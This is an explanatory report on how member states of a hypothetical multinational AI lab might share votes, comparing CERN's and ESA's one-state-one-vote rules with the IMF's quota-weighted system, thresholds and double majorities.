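# Contribution-weighted versus equal voting among the member states of a joint AI lab

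## What a joint AI lab is and what its members vote on

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several governments own and oversee and that develops advanced AI models, unlike a regulator, which supervises models that others build. The usual comparison is CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states have run together since 1954. Member states would send delegates to a council to vote on the lab's affairs, though the lab's treaty might give that body another name.

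How many votes each member state should get is an open question. The two obvious options are equal voting, which gives every state one vote regardless of its size or payments, and contribution-weighted voting, which gives a state more votes the more it pays or supplies.

### Why governments consider one

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for countries they call AI bridge powers. These countries have good researchers, useful data and some compute (computing power from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), but not enough to keep up with the leading developers alone. A bridge power can buy American or Chinese systems, but then a foreign government can restrict its access. If it holds back instead, it falls behind economically and militarily. The 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, call these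 outcomes dependency and weakness. They propose that bridge powers avoid both by sharing the cost of developing advanced AI.

Sharing makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries can train a model together and each run it at home.

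Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive single training run will cost about $0.5 billion in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They project that the cost of hardware for a leading compute cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years. Seven equal partners would each owe just under $3 billion for the 2028 cluster alone.

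These figures are extrapolations, and probably low. They multiply 2025 prices by past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The training figures leave out salaries and cover only one run, while a serious lab does more than one. The source also warns that the underlying data are unreliable and cites higher forecasts, including one from Anthropic's chief executive of runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

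The memo is brief on who would decide how to spend all this. It calls for quick decisions, oversight by member states and a leadership with room to run things. It mentions CERN, where payments are proportional, as a possible model for tying access to contributions. But it does not propose how many votes any state would have, and it leaves the founding members to make their own choices. This is understandable in a memo meant to recruit governments, but it postpones the question they would probably argue about first.

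The fear of dependency became less abstract in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, mentions the case and proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool large training runs, compute and some research, with a focus on robotics and industry. The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the figures in the Blueprint, because it also covers energy, chips and deployment.

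In Brookings' brief discussion of governance, members would get access in return for their contributions, professionals would make technical decisions, and major allocations would need a supermajority so that no single member could dominate or hold out. This leaves open whether the supermajority would be counted by states or by money, and two-thirds of the states and the contributors of two-thirds of the money can be very different coalitions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a different kind of plan, a US-led project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, in which other countries would influence only a small number of decisions.

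No joint AI lab is operating in December 2026. The closest is EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, which the French presidency announced on 2 December in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries are behind it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). It is planned as a non-profit research lab that combines public computing time with €800 million of private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. On the Blueprint's projections, this funding would pay for roughly one leading training run at 2026 prices. EFAI may not be a joint AI lab in the strict sense, since private partners are providing much of the money and may want a say of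 their own.

### What the council would decide

A vote is worth as much as the decisions it bears on. In a joint AI lab the main ones would be these:

- The budget, which fixes what every member pays, including those that voted against it.
- Training runs. A single large run could swallow most of a year's money, so choosing one means giving up others.
- The release of a finished model. Abecassis and colleagues list licensing it, running it centrally with access for members, and publishing it openly. Once anyone can download a model, no later vote can call it back.
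- New members. A newcomer brings money and perhaps compute, but it also shrinks everyone else's share of the votes and gains access to the lab's secrets.
- The director, who makes all the choices that come up between council meetings.

Existing organisations tend to require broad agreement on decisions like these. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US are building, requires unanimity to approve its budget, appoint its director-general or admit a new member. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board needs a two-thirds majority to approve its budget and appoint its director, and the World Trade Organization needs one to admit a member. These examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), whose author found the strictest rules around money, security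 and changes to the founding treaty. The author calls it a rough note, based on about 20 hours' work and partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful as an overview than as an authority on any one treaty.

### The three parts of a voting rule

A voting rule sets how many votes each member has, how many votes a proposal needs to pass, and which body votes. The last two can matter more than the first, which is the usual focus of arguments about fairness.

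A voting system can combine equal and weighted votes. Many weighted systems give every member the same number of basic votes and then add weighted votes, which can depend on different things. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, each member is assigned a quota that determines both its payment and most of its votes. In Intelsat, votes were based on the investment share, the percentage of the satellite system that a member financed and owned, which depended mainly on how much the member used the satellites. Members may also make in-kind contributions, meaning goods, staff or services instead of money, and somebody then has to put a price on them. A member's vote share is its votes as a percentage of all votes.

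The threshold is the amount of support a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is any required share above one half, such as two-thirds or 85%, and unanimity gives every member a veto. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, such as one of states and one of contributions. A blocking minority is any set of members with enough votes to stop a decision.

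In a hypothetical lab with three members, Country A pays 52% of the costs, B pays 30% and C pays 18%, and each country's share of the votes equals its share of the costs.

| A proposal needs | Who can pass it | Country A's position |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | A alone | Decides everything |
| Two-thirds | A with B (82%) or A with C (70%) | Can block, needs either partner |
| 75% | A with B (82%) | Can block, needs B |
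| 85% | A, B and C together | Can block, needs both partners |

The vote shares are the same in every row. At a simple majority, B's and C's votes never change the outcome. At two-thirds, A needs either B or C, so C's 18% gives it as much power as B's 30%. At 75%, C's votes have no effect, and at 85%, C can veto any decision. A state's power to decide the outcome depends on the threshold as well as its vote share, so a state that bargains only over its share can get a poor deal.

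Basic votes also affect the result. Suppose 100 votes are divided in proportion to payments and each country gets 10 basic votes as well. A now has 62 of 130 votes, or 47.7%. B and C have 68 between them, so under a simple majority rule they can outvote A, even though A pays more than half of the bill. They could also do this if each state had one vote. A double majority requires more than half of the 100 payment-weighted votes and more than half of the states. This protects both sides, because A needs one partner to pass anything, and B and C cannot pass anything without A.

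Raising the threshold makes it harder for a majority to exploit the other members, but it also makes it harder to decide anything. Posner and Sykes (2014) argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that much of the trouble in international bodies comes from the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests. They blame this difficulty more than great powers or weak international law.

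A council of all members can make a decision itself or delegate it to a smaller board or the director. In the earlier example, three countries hold 52%, 30% and 18% of the votes. If releasing a model takes a two-thirds majority but choosing the director takes a simple majority, country A can choose the director alone with its 52%. If the director plans the training runs, A effectively controls those too, and the two-thirds rule on release applies only once the model exists.

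### From unanimity to weighted votes

Early international organisations mostly required unanimity, on the theory that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) quotes the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil, who held while drafting the League of Nations' covenant that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous". By then, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had already begun to use majority votes, which states could tolerate because the subjects were narrow and the delegates were often experts. The League itself gradually moved towards majority procedures.

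Weighted voting is older than the League of Nations. Zamora's earliest example, from 1804, is a Rhine navigation commission that used weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. In some later bodies, such as the International Institute of Agriculture, each state chose its own contribution class and got the votes attached to it. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight votes by exports and imports.

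In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference set up the IMF and the World Bank, whose founders tied votes to an estimate of each member's economic strength, so a state could no longer choose its own level. Western powers wanted the larger weights to keep control. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recounts that weaker states feared what later policy changes might do to them. Most of the United Nations system kept equal votes, with vetoes for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries pressed for more votes in the weighted bodies.

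*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) records the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. "Majority" here means equal votes with no individual veto, and "weighted" means unequal votes, both at any threshold. The count covers only ordinary decisions by each organisation's highest body. A single label can hide differences between types of decision. ITER, for example, has weighted votes but needs unanimity for its budget.

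Weighted voting is common in development banks and commodity organisations, which depend on a few members' money or exports. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and being a security organisation raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. In the model, unanimity has roughly even odds in an organisation with about five founders and none of these features. With more than 40 founders, the probability of majority voting is above 90%.

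A joint AI lab does not fit this pattern neatly. It would probably have few founders and do a good deal of national security work, which points to unanimity. Like a bank, it would also depend on a few wealthy members, which points to weighted votes. A coffee or tin organisation can count exports, but a lab has no single obvious measure of what its members contribute.

In many organisations, delegates rarely vote and instead adopt a text by consensus when nobody objects strongly enough to force a vote. Blake and Payton did not code consensus separately, but Gould (2016) built a dataset that does and tries to explain its growing use. The formal rule still matters under consensus because delegates can work out whether a proposal would pass a vote. The Inter-American Development Bank makes most decisions by consensus, yet members have withdrawn loan proposals that would have failed a formal vote.

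## One vote per state: CERN and the European Space Agency

CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) give every member state one vote, although their members pay very different amounts. Germany's bill for CERN's 2026 budget is about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's is about 2 million. CERN's council has voted this way since 1954, so equal voting can last even when payments are unequal. Both organisations also have less visible ways to protect the members that pay most, which helps.

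### CERN's council

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote. Ordinary matters need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and the annual budget needs two-thirds of those voting. Approving a new programme, appointing the director-general or setting the scale of contributions needs two-thirds of all members, present or not. Members must agree unanimously to admit a new state, and every member must accept an amendment to the convention in writing.

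Every three years the council sets each member's share of contributions based on its average net national income over the three latest years with statistics, and it can reduce the share of a state with a low income per head. It can also cap what any one member pays towards a programme. The convention doesn't specify the cap. Two-thirds of all members must agree to set one, and any state in the programme can then veto a change to it.

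On CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4%, the UK 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia 0.17%. The four largest payers cover 58% of the budget but hold only 4 of the 25 votes. A two-thirds majority takes 17 votes, and the 17 smallest payers cover less than 23% of the costs. Under the convention's rules alone, those 17 could pass a budget against the eight countries that pay the rest.

According to Forethought, outside observers pushed for weighted votes when CERN was founded, and the choice of equal ones was controversial. This is a single line about a debate seventy years ago, so it is weak evidence. The final articles of CERN's convention are more telling, because they allowed it to enter into force only after seven states had ratified it, and those seven had to account for at least 75% of the contributions. The size of a state's contribution therefore mattered in bringing CERN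 into existence, though it did not affect the state's vote in the council afterwards.

Equal votes were probably also easier to accept because CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the lab to publish its results or make them generally available. A member that loses a vote may have to pay for an experiment it didn't want, but the experiment doesn't give a rival secret knowledge.

Members can also limit what they sign up to. Under the convention as amended in 1971, a state must take part in at least one of the activities that make up the basic programme. Beyond that, it chooses its programmes, pays only for those, and generally votes only on those. A state can lose its vote if it owes more than the contributions due for the current and previous years combined, but two-thirds of all members can still let it vote if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

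### Where CERN counts money

Before the council votes on a budget, the proposal goes through the Finance Committee, where every member state also has a seat and one vote. The committee tries to reach consensus, but if it has to hold a formal vote on an important item, it counts contributions as well as states.

A draft resolution by CERN would require members that pay two-thirds of the contributions to back the committee's recommendations on the annual budget, the medium-term plan and the adjustment for rising costs, so that financial decisions have satisfactory support "in terms of budgetary contributions". Later, while CERN was still building its current collider, the *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* extended the idea to most of the committee's other business, with a lower threshold of 51%. One reason was that CERN expected more members, which would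 have made it easier for many small contributors to outvote a few large ones.

The rules in CERN (2022) are stricter on the budget. Two-thirds of the members voting must be in favour, and they must pay 70% of the contributions of all members present, with abstentions counting as votes against, and 51% of the contributions of the whole membership. The scale of contributions needs approval from two-thirds of all members, who must together pay 51% of all contributions. Contract awards need only a simple majority of states, regardless of their contributions.

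On the 2026 scale, the 17 smallest payers would fail the budget test by a wide margin. Germany could not block a budget alone, but if every member state attended, it could with the UK, France or Italy. With Italy it would be close, because the two countries together pay 30.08%.

The council is free to ignore the committee, and each state has one vote there regardless of how much it contributes. According to the draft extending the procedure, the council had in practice never contradicted a committee recommendation, and this should continue. So "one state, one vote" accurately describes CERN's council but is misleading about how CERN sets its budget. Blake and Payton's count of voting rules would miss this difference because it covers only each organisation's highest body.

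### ESA's mandatory and optional programmes

ESA has 23 members. Each has one vote under the ESA convention (ESA, 2010), but the agency's work falls into two parts with different rules.

Every member takes part in the mandatory activities, which include the science programme, basic technological research and studies of future projects. Each member's payment is based on its national income and capped at 25% of the total. A majority of all members approves the activities. The members must then agree unanimously on the agency's funding for the next five years. Towards the end of the third year they agree on a new five-year figure, which replaces the old one before it runs out. Each year, two-thirds of all members must adopt the general budget within that figure.

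Unanimity protects a large payer from a majority that wants to spend its money, but it also lets a state as small as Estonia block a decision. ESA's members did agree on the total for 2026–2030 in Bremen in November 2025, and the science programme will grow by 3.5% a year on top of inflation.

Launchers, exploration, Earth observation and most other large projects are optional. An optional programme goes through these steps:

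1. A majority of all members accepts the proposal as an ESA programme. States that have no intention of paying can vote at this stage.
2. Any state that wants to stay out has three months to declare this formally. A state that makes no declaration is in.
3. The participating states draw up a declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its budget, each state's share and the first binding commitment. A state that cannot accept the terms drops out.
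4. Two-thirds of the participating states adopt the programme's budget each year. The other members have no vote on matters that concern only this programme.
5. To start a new phase, the programme needs the votes of two-thirds of the participating states, and these must also provide two-thirds of the contributions. If the vote fails, the states that want to go on can make their own arrangements.
6. If costs run more than 20% over budget, any participating state may withdraw.

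At step 5 ESA, like CERN's Finance Committee, counts money as well as states.

ESA also takes away votes for non-payment sooner than CERN does. A member loses its vote in the council when its arrears exceed its contributions for the current year. If it is that far behind on a single programme, it loses its vote on that programme. As at CERN, two-thirds of all members can make an exception.

By default, shares in an optional programme also follow national income, unless the participants unanimously agree otherwise. In practice, each state chooses how much to pledge at a ministerial meeting about every three years. ESA (2025) puts the total pledged at the Bremen meeting at €22.3 billion, its highest ever. Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* lists the largest national pledges, along with Poland's.

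| Member state | 2022 pledge (€ billion) | 2025 pledge (€ billion) | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.48 | 5.07 | 23% |
| France | 3.14 | 3.60 | 16% |
| Italy | 3.06 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.85 | 8% |
| UK | 1.88 | 1.71 | 8% |
| Poland | 0.19 | 0.73 | 3% |

Poland nearly quadrupled its pledge and the UK cut its own, and each still has exactly one vote.

The voluntary part of ESA funding is much larger than the mandatory part. DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025) reports about €1.3 billion for mandatory activities and €3.8 billion for optional ones, so Germany itself chose the size of roughly three-quarters of its payment. Other countries' votes matter much less for that money, because Germany can pledge less next time.

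The programme tables in ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) show how freely states choose what to fund. Spain is the only contributor to a €325 million component of an Earth observation programme. Luxembourg pledged €11.4 million to a project for a digital model of the Earth, about four times Germany's pledge. ESA sought €3.77 billion for its exploration programme, which covers the Moon, Mars and low Earth orbit. States pledged €2.98 billion, which left the programme about a fifth short without any council vote to cut it.

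Germany provides 30% of the money pledged for exploration, Italy 28% and France 11%. If votes on a new phase were weighted by those shares, none of the three could block it alone, but any two could block it together.

### Contracts in proportion to payments

ESA spends much of its money on contracts with industry, and under its convention it tries to send that money back to the countries it came from, a policy usually called geographical return. ESA calculates a return coefficient for each member by dividing its share of the value of all contracts by its share of all contributions. A state that contributes 10% of the money and whose firms win 8% of the contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.8. ESA also weights contracts by technological interest, so advanced work can count for more than routine work at the same price.

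Ideally, every member has a coefficient of 1, and the council cannot set the minimum below 0.8. If a member looks likely to fall below the minimum, the director-general must propose a remedy, which takes priority over the normal rules for placing contracts.

Guaranteeing each country's firms a share of the work makes equal voting much easier for a large contributor to accept. Germany has 1 vote in 23, but its firms can expect close to 23% of the work, whichever way the council votes. The guarantee reduces efficiency because it sometimes conflicts with competitive bidding, which the convention requires except where it is incompatible with the agency's other industrial aims.

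CERN has a weaker version of ESA's industrial return policy. Its *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* sorts countries by how much supply work they get back, and gives some of those with low returns access to limited tendering. In the list for March 2026 to February 2027, Germany and the UK, the two largest payers, are both "poorly balanced". Neither has left, so a good industrial return is evidently not essential. But CERN's whole annual budget is about a quarter of what Germany alone pledged to ESA in 2025, and governments may care more about returns as the sums grow.

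### Does the largest payer have a veto?

CERN is now running something close to a test of the common assumption that a country paying a fifth of the budget can stop anything it dislikes, regardless of the treaty's rules. The Future Circular Collider (FCC) would succeed the Large Hadron Collider, have a ring more than three times as long, and cost about €16 billion.

In 2024 Germany's research ministry told a meeting of German particle physicists that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable". Research Professional News' *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024) called this an unprecedentedly negative public comment. The ministry was objecting to an expected German contribution of €4–5 billion, according to the same outlet's *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. That would be at least a quarter of the total, compared with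 Germany's usual fifth. Three other members said they were undecided.

On paper, Germany's position is weak. A new programme needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, so 17 others could approve it without Germany. If the FCC came before the Finance Committee as a separate project, the 70% test would apply, and Germany would need an ally that contributes about as much as Italy to block the project.

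Germany has stronger leverage in its ability to stay out. If the council makes the FCC a separate programme, a member that doesn't join pays nothing towards it. On the current scale, if Germany stayed out, the other 24 members would each have to pay about a quarter more. Some of them would presumably begin to have doubts too.

The project has continued regardless. CERN published a feasibility study in March 2025, and in December its director-general reported to the council on talks with individual members about the approval, funding and governance of the FCC, according to the minutes (CERN, 2025). On 22 May 2026 the council named the first stage of the FCC, an electron–positron collider, as the preferred option for CERN's next flagship (CERN Courier, 2026). It did not approve construction, but asked the management to develop a "financially feasible funding plan" with members, non-members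 and the EU, according to CERN's statement on the meeting. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) describes the next step as a go/no-go decision by 2028. In October 2026 the director-general, Mark Thomson, was still making the case to European governments, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) listed Germany's doubts among the obstacles.

If Germany had a real veto, the project would probably have ended in 2024. Research Professional News had heard that Germany had already objected privately in the council, and suspected that the ministry went public because those objections had not worked. A country with a veto would not need to go public. Still, two years later the council has approved nothing and wants to see the funding first. It is hard to say how much of this caution is due to Germany, since any government would want a funding plan for a €16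 billion machine and other members also had doubts.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the usual one: a large payer at CERN can make it much more expensive for the other members to go ahead with a project, but it can't stop them from wanting it. Whether that amounts to a veto over the FCC will be clearer in 2028.

Large contributors can also get favours outside the voting rules. Germany is the largest contributor to ESA's exploration programme. At the Bremen meeting, ESA announced that a German would be the first European astronaut to fly around the Moon, and the head of the German space agency credited Germany's long commitment to exploration. DLR also reports that ESA will gradually move its exploration directorate, with about 250 employees, from the Netherlands to Cologne.

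### What a lab with one model could copy

People who want a "CERN for AI" are usually thinking of CERN's treaty, public funding and independence. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of a European confederation of AI research laboratories, list six features behind CERN's success, and the number of votes per state is not one of them. They also list stable, long-term funding, which they say the treaty secures. The treaty fixes how members share the costs, but the council sets the budget every year, and a member that gives notice can leave at the end of the following financial year. CERN's funding has been stable mostly because its members have kept wanting to pay.

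Of ESA's features, optional programmes would transfer least well to a joint AI lab. They work at ESA because a state can pay for a weather satellite and skip the Moon lander, but a language model can't be divided this way. If a member sat out a training run, the others would have to either give it the finished model anyway, which invites free-riding, or deny it the lab's main product. ESA leans towards the second option, since its convention entitles a state to a programme's products if it helped to fund them. Some work around the model could still be optional, such as data centres in particular countries or versions adapted for robotics.

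Without opt-outs, equal votes become harder for a large contributor to accept. Germany readily accepts its single vote at ESA partly because it chooses where most of its money goes. In a lab with one model, nearly all of the money would go into a shared budget, so the fair comparison is with ESA's mandatory activities, where members insisted on unanimous agreement on the total budget.

ESA's rule for starting new phases of a programme is more promising. A lab could treat each generation of its model as a phase, and start the next one only if two-thirds of the members, together providing two-thirds of the money, voted for it. As at ESA, a state that left would keep the rights it had already acquired, including rights to the models it had helped to pay for. It would also take a good deal of know-how with it, which matters more for advanced AI than for most satellites.

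Five-year budgets set by unanimity would suit a joint AI lab badly. ESA's science budget will grow by 3.5% a year above inflation, while Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise about thirteenfold between 2025 and 2028. Members would have to agree on a sum that looked absurdly large at the start of the period or one that was too small to be useful by the end. Any single state could also freeze the lab at last year's size by refusing to agree on a new figure.

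Whether the 25% ceiling on each state's contribution is useful depends on how many states join. Three members paying 25% each would leave a quarter of the bill unpaid, and four could cover it only by paying equal shares. With seven, one could pay 25% and the others an average of 12.5% each. That is realistic for a group of middle-sized economies, but not for a lab that expects one country to pay half.

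A joint AI lab could easily copy CERN's rule that a state loses its vote if it doesn't pay, but the deadline should be shorter. A CERN member could pay nothing for almost two years and still vote, and a lab might train several models in that time.

Geographical return would be difficult for a joint AI lab because much of its money would go on chips, which only a few companies can supply. Most members would have no firm that could win those contracts. The lab could instead spread its data centres, research sites and staff among the members, but good researchers benefit from working in the same place, and large training runs are easier at a single site.

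CERN's financial majority may be the most useful rule for a joint AI lab to borrow. It leaves every state with one vote in the council, which is what the smaller members care about, and it stops them from passing a budget that the larger ones won't fund. A new lab should write the rule into its treaty, though, because CERN relies on its council's habit of following the Finance Committee, and a new council won't have that habit yet.

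It also covers only money. CERN does not need a special rule for releasing its results, because its convention already requires publication. A joint AI lab would have to decide whether to publish each model, and under CERN's default rule a simple majority of states could approve it. With CERN's present membership, 13 countries that together pay 12.5% of the budget could release a model over the objections of the other 12.

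## Votes set by an economic formula: the IMF

In 2008 the IMF's members agreed on a formula for calculating each country's quota from economic statistics. The quota determines how much a country pays in and most of its votes. This way of weighting votes is less neutral than it looks, because the members apply the formula only in part and changing quotas takes 85% of the votes. As a result, vote shares have changed much more slowly than the world economy.

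### What a quota does

A quota is a sum of money in special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, each worth about $1.30 at the end of 2024. The *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026) list what depends on a member's quota: its compulsory payment, its votes (which also include basic votes), the amount it may borrow, and its share of any new SDRs the IMF creates for all members. In the early 2010s, a member could normally borrow up to 200% of its quota a year, according to the IMF.

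A quota payment is more like a deposit than a fee. A member pays up to a quarter of its quota in SDRs or a major currency and the rest in its own currency, and gets a claim on the IMF in return. *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, by Ranck and Smith, explains that the US Treasury treats its quota as a reserve asset that earns interest. A joint AI lab would spend its members' money on training runs and could not give it back, so its members would probably fight harder than IMF members do over who pays what.

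Using one number for all these purposes causes problems. A poor country may need large loans, but its small economy gives it a small quota. A larger quota would let it borrow more, but would also require it to contribute more and would reduce every other member's vote share.

### The 2008 formula

The formula has four variables. Each is the member's share of the total for all members:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

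The IMF publishes these weights. The variables are:

- GDP, a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences and raises the figure for most poorer countries.
- Openness, the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world.
- Variability, a measure of how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and so of how likely it is to need a loan.
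- Reserves, its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets.

Suppose a country has 8% of world GDP at market rates and 13% at purchasing power parity. Its blended GDP share is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10%. If it also has 6% of openness, 5% of variability and 20% of reserves, the sum in the brackets is 5 + 1.8 + 0.75 + 1 = 8.55%.

The exponent of 0.95 (IMF 2010) narrows the differences between large and small countries. If one country's sum is 1,000 times another's, its calculated share is only about 700 times as large. The IMF then scales the shares to add up to 100%.

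The result is only a guide. Members usually apply the formula to newly created quotas and leave existing ones alone, so past bargains persist. Belgium has 65,559 votes and Indonesia has 47,936, although Indonesia's economy is about twice as large at market exchange rates. Belgium's heavy foreign trade explains part of this gap, but critics also object to the formula's openness variable. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) argue in *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report on IMF reform, that this variable counts cross-border flows twice and so favours rich countries. For instance, a country that imports parts and exports the finished machine gets credit for the parts both when they arrive and when they leave. They also argue that market exchange rates understate the size of developing economies.

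### The votes of the US and Tuvalu

Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.502% of all votes. On 30 April 2025 there were 5,041,052 votes in total (IMF 2025), so each of the 191 members had 1,452 basic votes.

| Member | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total votes | Vote share | Vote share without basic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
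| US | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% | 17.42% |
| China | 304,829 | 1,452 | 306,281 | 6.08% | 6.40% |
| Ethiopia | 3,007 | 1,452 | 4,459 | 0.088% | 0.063% |
| Tuvalu | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.029% | 0.0005% |

Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, has a quota of SDR 2.5 million (about $3.3 million). The US quota is SDR 83 billion (about $108 billion). Basic votes, which every member receives in equal number, give Tuvalu 59 times as many votes as its quota alone would. Tuvalu therefore pays about $2,200 per vote, while the US pays about $130,000. The US has 563 times as many votes as Tuvalu, but would have 33,000 times as many if votes depended only on quotas.

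But a 59-fold increase on almost no votes still leaves very few. The basic votes of all 191 members total 277,332, fewer than China's votes alone. Basic votes raise the voting share of any member whose quota is below the average of about SDR 2.5 billion, so even Greece gains slightly. They matter most to a few dozen very small states.

Tuvalu also rarely votes by itself. It has its own seat on the Board of Governors, which represents every member and normally meets once a year. Most decisions go to an Executive Board of 25 directors, and Tuvalu shares a director with 14 other countries. The director casts the group's 190,379 votes as a unit, and Australia and South Korea hold 81% of them.

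The basic votes' share of the total has also shrunk over time. The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up 11.3% of all votes, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Civil society calls for a meaningful quota reform* (2023). The number stayed at 250 while quotas grew, and by the 2000s basic votes made up only about 2% of the total. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled them and fixed their share. A joint AI lab that wanted basic votes should set them as a percentage of all votes from the start, because its budget would probably grow much faster than the IMF's quotas have.

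### The 85% threshold and the American veto

The IMF approves loans and most policies by simple majority, according to *The International Monetary Fund*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. Some financial decisions, such as distributing the IMF's reserves, need 70% of the votes. Changes to quotas need 85%. Amending the treaty needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes.

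The other 190 members together hold 83.51% of the votes, so they cannot reach 85% without the US. No other country can block an 85% decision alone, but groups can. Japan, China and Germany together have 17.5%, and the five largest EU members have 16.0%. The US needs partners to block a decision that requires 70%. With Japan and Germany it would have 27.9%, and adding France would take it past 30%.

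A veto is only one kind of power. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure, counts how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it. In the earlier example of a lab whose members hold 52%, 30% and 18% of the votes, country A holds every decisive position under a simple majority. At two-thirds it holds three of the five, or 60%. At 85%, where all three members must agree, it holds a third. A keeps its veto at every threshold, but raising the threshold makes it harder for A to get anything passed.

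*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews earlier research, including Leech (2002), who found that the US has much more power at the IMF than its vote share suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the threshold for passing a decision rises. Leech also found that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. The rule helps the US block changes it opposes but does little to help it bring about changes it wants.

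### Why a state cannot buy more votes

Apart from the basic votes, every member pays the same price per vote. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, argue that fixed prices favour richer countries, because each vote costs them less relative to their GDP. But a rich country cannot simply buy more votes at the IMF. Its quota can grow only if members holding 85% of the votes agree, and they have little reason to, because a larger share for one member means smaller shares for the rest.

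A government can still lend the IMF extra money, but it gets no votes for doing so. Under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line from 40 participants, Japan provides 18.39% of the total, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Japan holds 6.47% of quotas and 6.14% of votes. If votes were proportional to these loans, it would have its own veto. Japan has also committed SDR 19 billion in a separate bilateral loan, the largest of any lender that had extended its loan by October 2025.

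Lending the IMF extra money does not earn a government extra votes, which protects small members from a rich country that might want to buy control. The IMF therefore raises a lot of its money from governments that get no say in return, which works partly because they expect to be repaid. A lab could not promise repayment, so if it took extra money without giving extra votes, it would have to offer something else, such as more access to its models.

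### How the weights go stale

The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years. In December 2010 the Board of Governors agreed to double them and to shift shares towards fast-growing economies such as China, Brazil and Mexico. The package included a treaty amendment, so it needed the double majority, and the US then had 16.75% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) noted that US approval was essential and that, more than three years after the deal, the US had not given it.

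Congress approved the package in December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016. China's vote share rose from 3.8% to about 6.1%. The US share has fallen only slightly, from 16.75% then to 16.49% now. The US government had helped negotiate the reform, but Ranck and Smith write that the executive and Congress then struggled for five years to agree on it. In practice, a country's veto may belong to its legislature, which did not take part in the negotiations. Some observers also count the delay among China's reasons for founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

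The 2010 deal also brought the next review, the fifteenth, forward to January 2014. That review ended in 2020 without any change in quotas.

In the sixteenth review, the governors avoided the argument about shares by agreeing to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave each member's share the same. The agreement, made in December 2023, would raise total quotas from about SDR 476 billion to 715 billion and cut back the NAB in exchange. The increase has not taken effect. It needs the written consent of members with 85% of the quotas, and by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented. The US, Italy and Mexico were not among them. The US has about 17.4% of the quotas, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent.

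In November 2024, the Executive Board gave members six more months to consent to the quota increase, and it extended the deadline again in May and November 2025. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records a fourth extension in May 2026, which moved the deadline to 15 November. Each extension needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so keeping the increase pending is easier than completing it.

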